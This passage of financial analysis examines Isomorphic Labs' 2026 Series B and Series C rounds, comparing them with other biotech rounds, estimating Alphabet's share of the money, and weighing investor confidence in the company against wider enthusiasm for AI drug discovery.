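In May, BioCentury's *Isomorphic aims to scale new predictive AI model with $2.1B* (2026) ranked the Series B second to Altos's round among the biotech venture rounds in BioCentury's database. The Series C is two thirds larger than the Altos round, but some of the money came from Isomorphic's owner, so the comparison overstates outside investment. If Alphabet and its two funds bought more than 40% of the Series C, outsiders invested less than Altos raised. If they bought about 73%, which was probably their share of the Series B, outsiders invested $1.35 billion.

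*The 50 best-funded biotech companies of 2026* (Buntz, 2026) left Isomorphic out of its ranking for a similar reason. Buntz wrote in August that Isomorphic didn't count as an independent start-up because Alphabet still controlled at least 75% of its shares and votes. That threshold matches the top band in the UK company register, so it may overstate Alphabet's real stake. Rakuten Medical ranked first with just over $809 million from all its private rounds combined, less than a sixth of Isomorphic's Series C.

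The consultancy Galen Growth argued that the mix of investors in the Series B was more informative than its size, because state funds, Alphabet and venture firms had all backed the same company. But Thrive and the three state-backed funds together probably supplied little more than a quarter of the money in that round.

*Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026) cites Quartz figures showing that drug-discovery start-ups had raised a record $23.2 billion in 2026 by the time of the Series C. It is unclear whether that total includes the new round. Isomorphic, which has no drug in trials, received 22% of the year's funding if it does, and 18% of the combined total if it doesn't.

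### Belief in Isomorphic or a rush into AI

In September 2025, Scott Schoenhaus, an analyst at KeyBanc, told Fortune (2025) that biotech funding had "dried up", which he blamed largely on high interest rates. By the middle of 2026, funding had recovered strongly. BioPharma Dive counted more than $9.1 billion of venture funding in the first half of the year for companies backed by the 26 firms it tracks, the highest first-half total since at least 2022. Isomorphic raised both of its largest rounds in this much stronger funding market.

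Isomorphic's competitors benefited as well. Chai's valuation rose from $1.3 billion to $3.8 billion in seven months, though it also released a better model and signed up large drug companies in that time. Nor was it unusual that Isomorphic's round was oversubscribed. Pennic (2026), in *Chai Discovery Raises $400M to Accelerate AI-Driven Molecular Design Platform*, called Chai's round "heavily oversubscribed", and Buntz described a $100 million round at Rakuten Medical as "oversubscribed".

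Comparing share prices would help separate enthusiasm for Isomorphic from enthusiasm for the whole field. If both of Chai's valuations are post-money, its shares rose about 2.6-fold between the two rounds, before allowing for any new staff options. Assuming Isomorphic's pre-money valuation in November was $45 billion, its shares rose more than that only if the Series B valued the company at less than about $17 billion. Isomorphic has not disclosed that May valuation, so a general rise in the price of AI drug companies could account for all of its gain or only part of it.

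However, the rush does not explain the size of the round well. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI in drug discovery market?* counts 31 funding deals for AI drug discovery in 2025, worth $2.69 billion in total, and Isomorphic raised almost twice that in one round. Investors were also still selective about large investments. In BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026*, Zercher said that many of the biggest early rounds went to companies at least five years old with fairly mature operations, some of them already running trials. Isomorphic was old enough but had not disclosed a clinical candidate, so investors must have valued something else about it.

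The investors may have invested because of IsoDDE, Hassabis's record, or the expectation that Alphabet will keep paying. An investor that trusts Alphabet to support Isomorphic through several failed drugs can justify a high price with much less confidence in any one drug. The investors' motives would be easier to tell apart if AI valuations fell while Isomorphic still needed money, especially if Alphabet bought little of the next round and a biotech specialist agreed to lead it.
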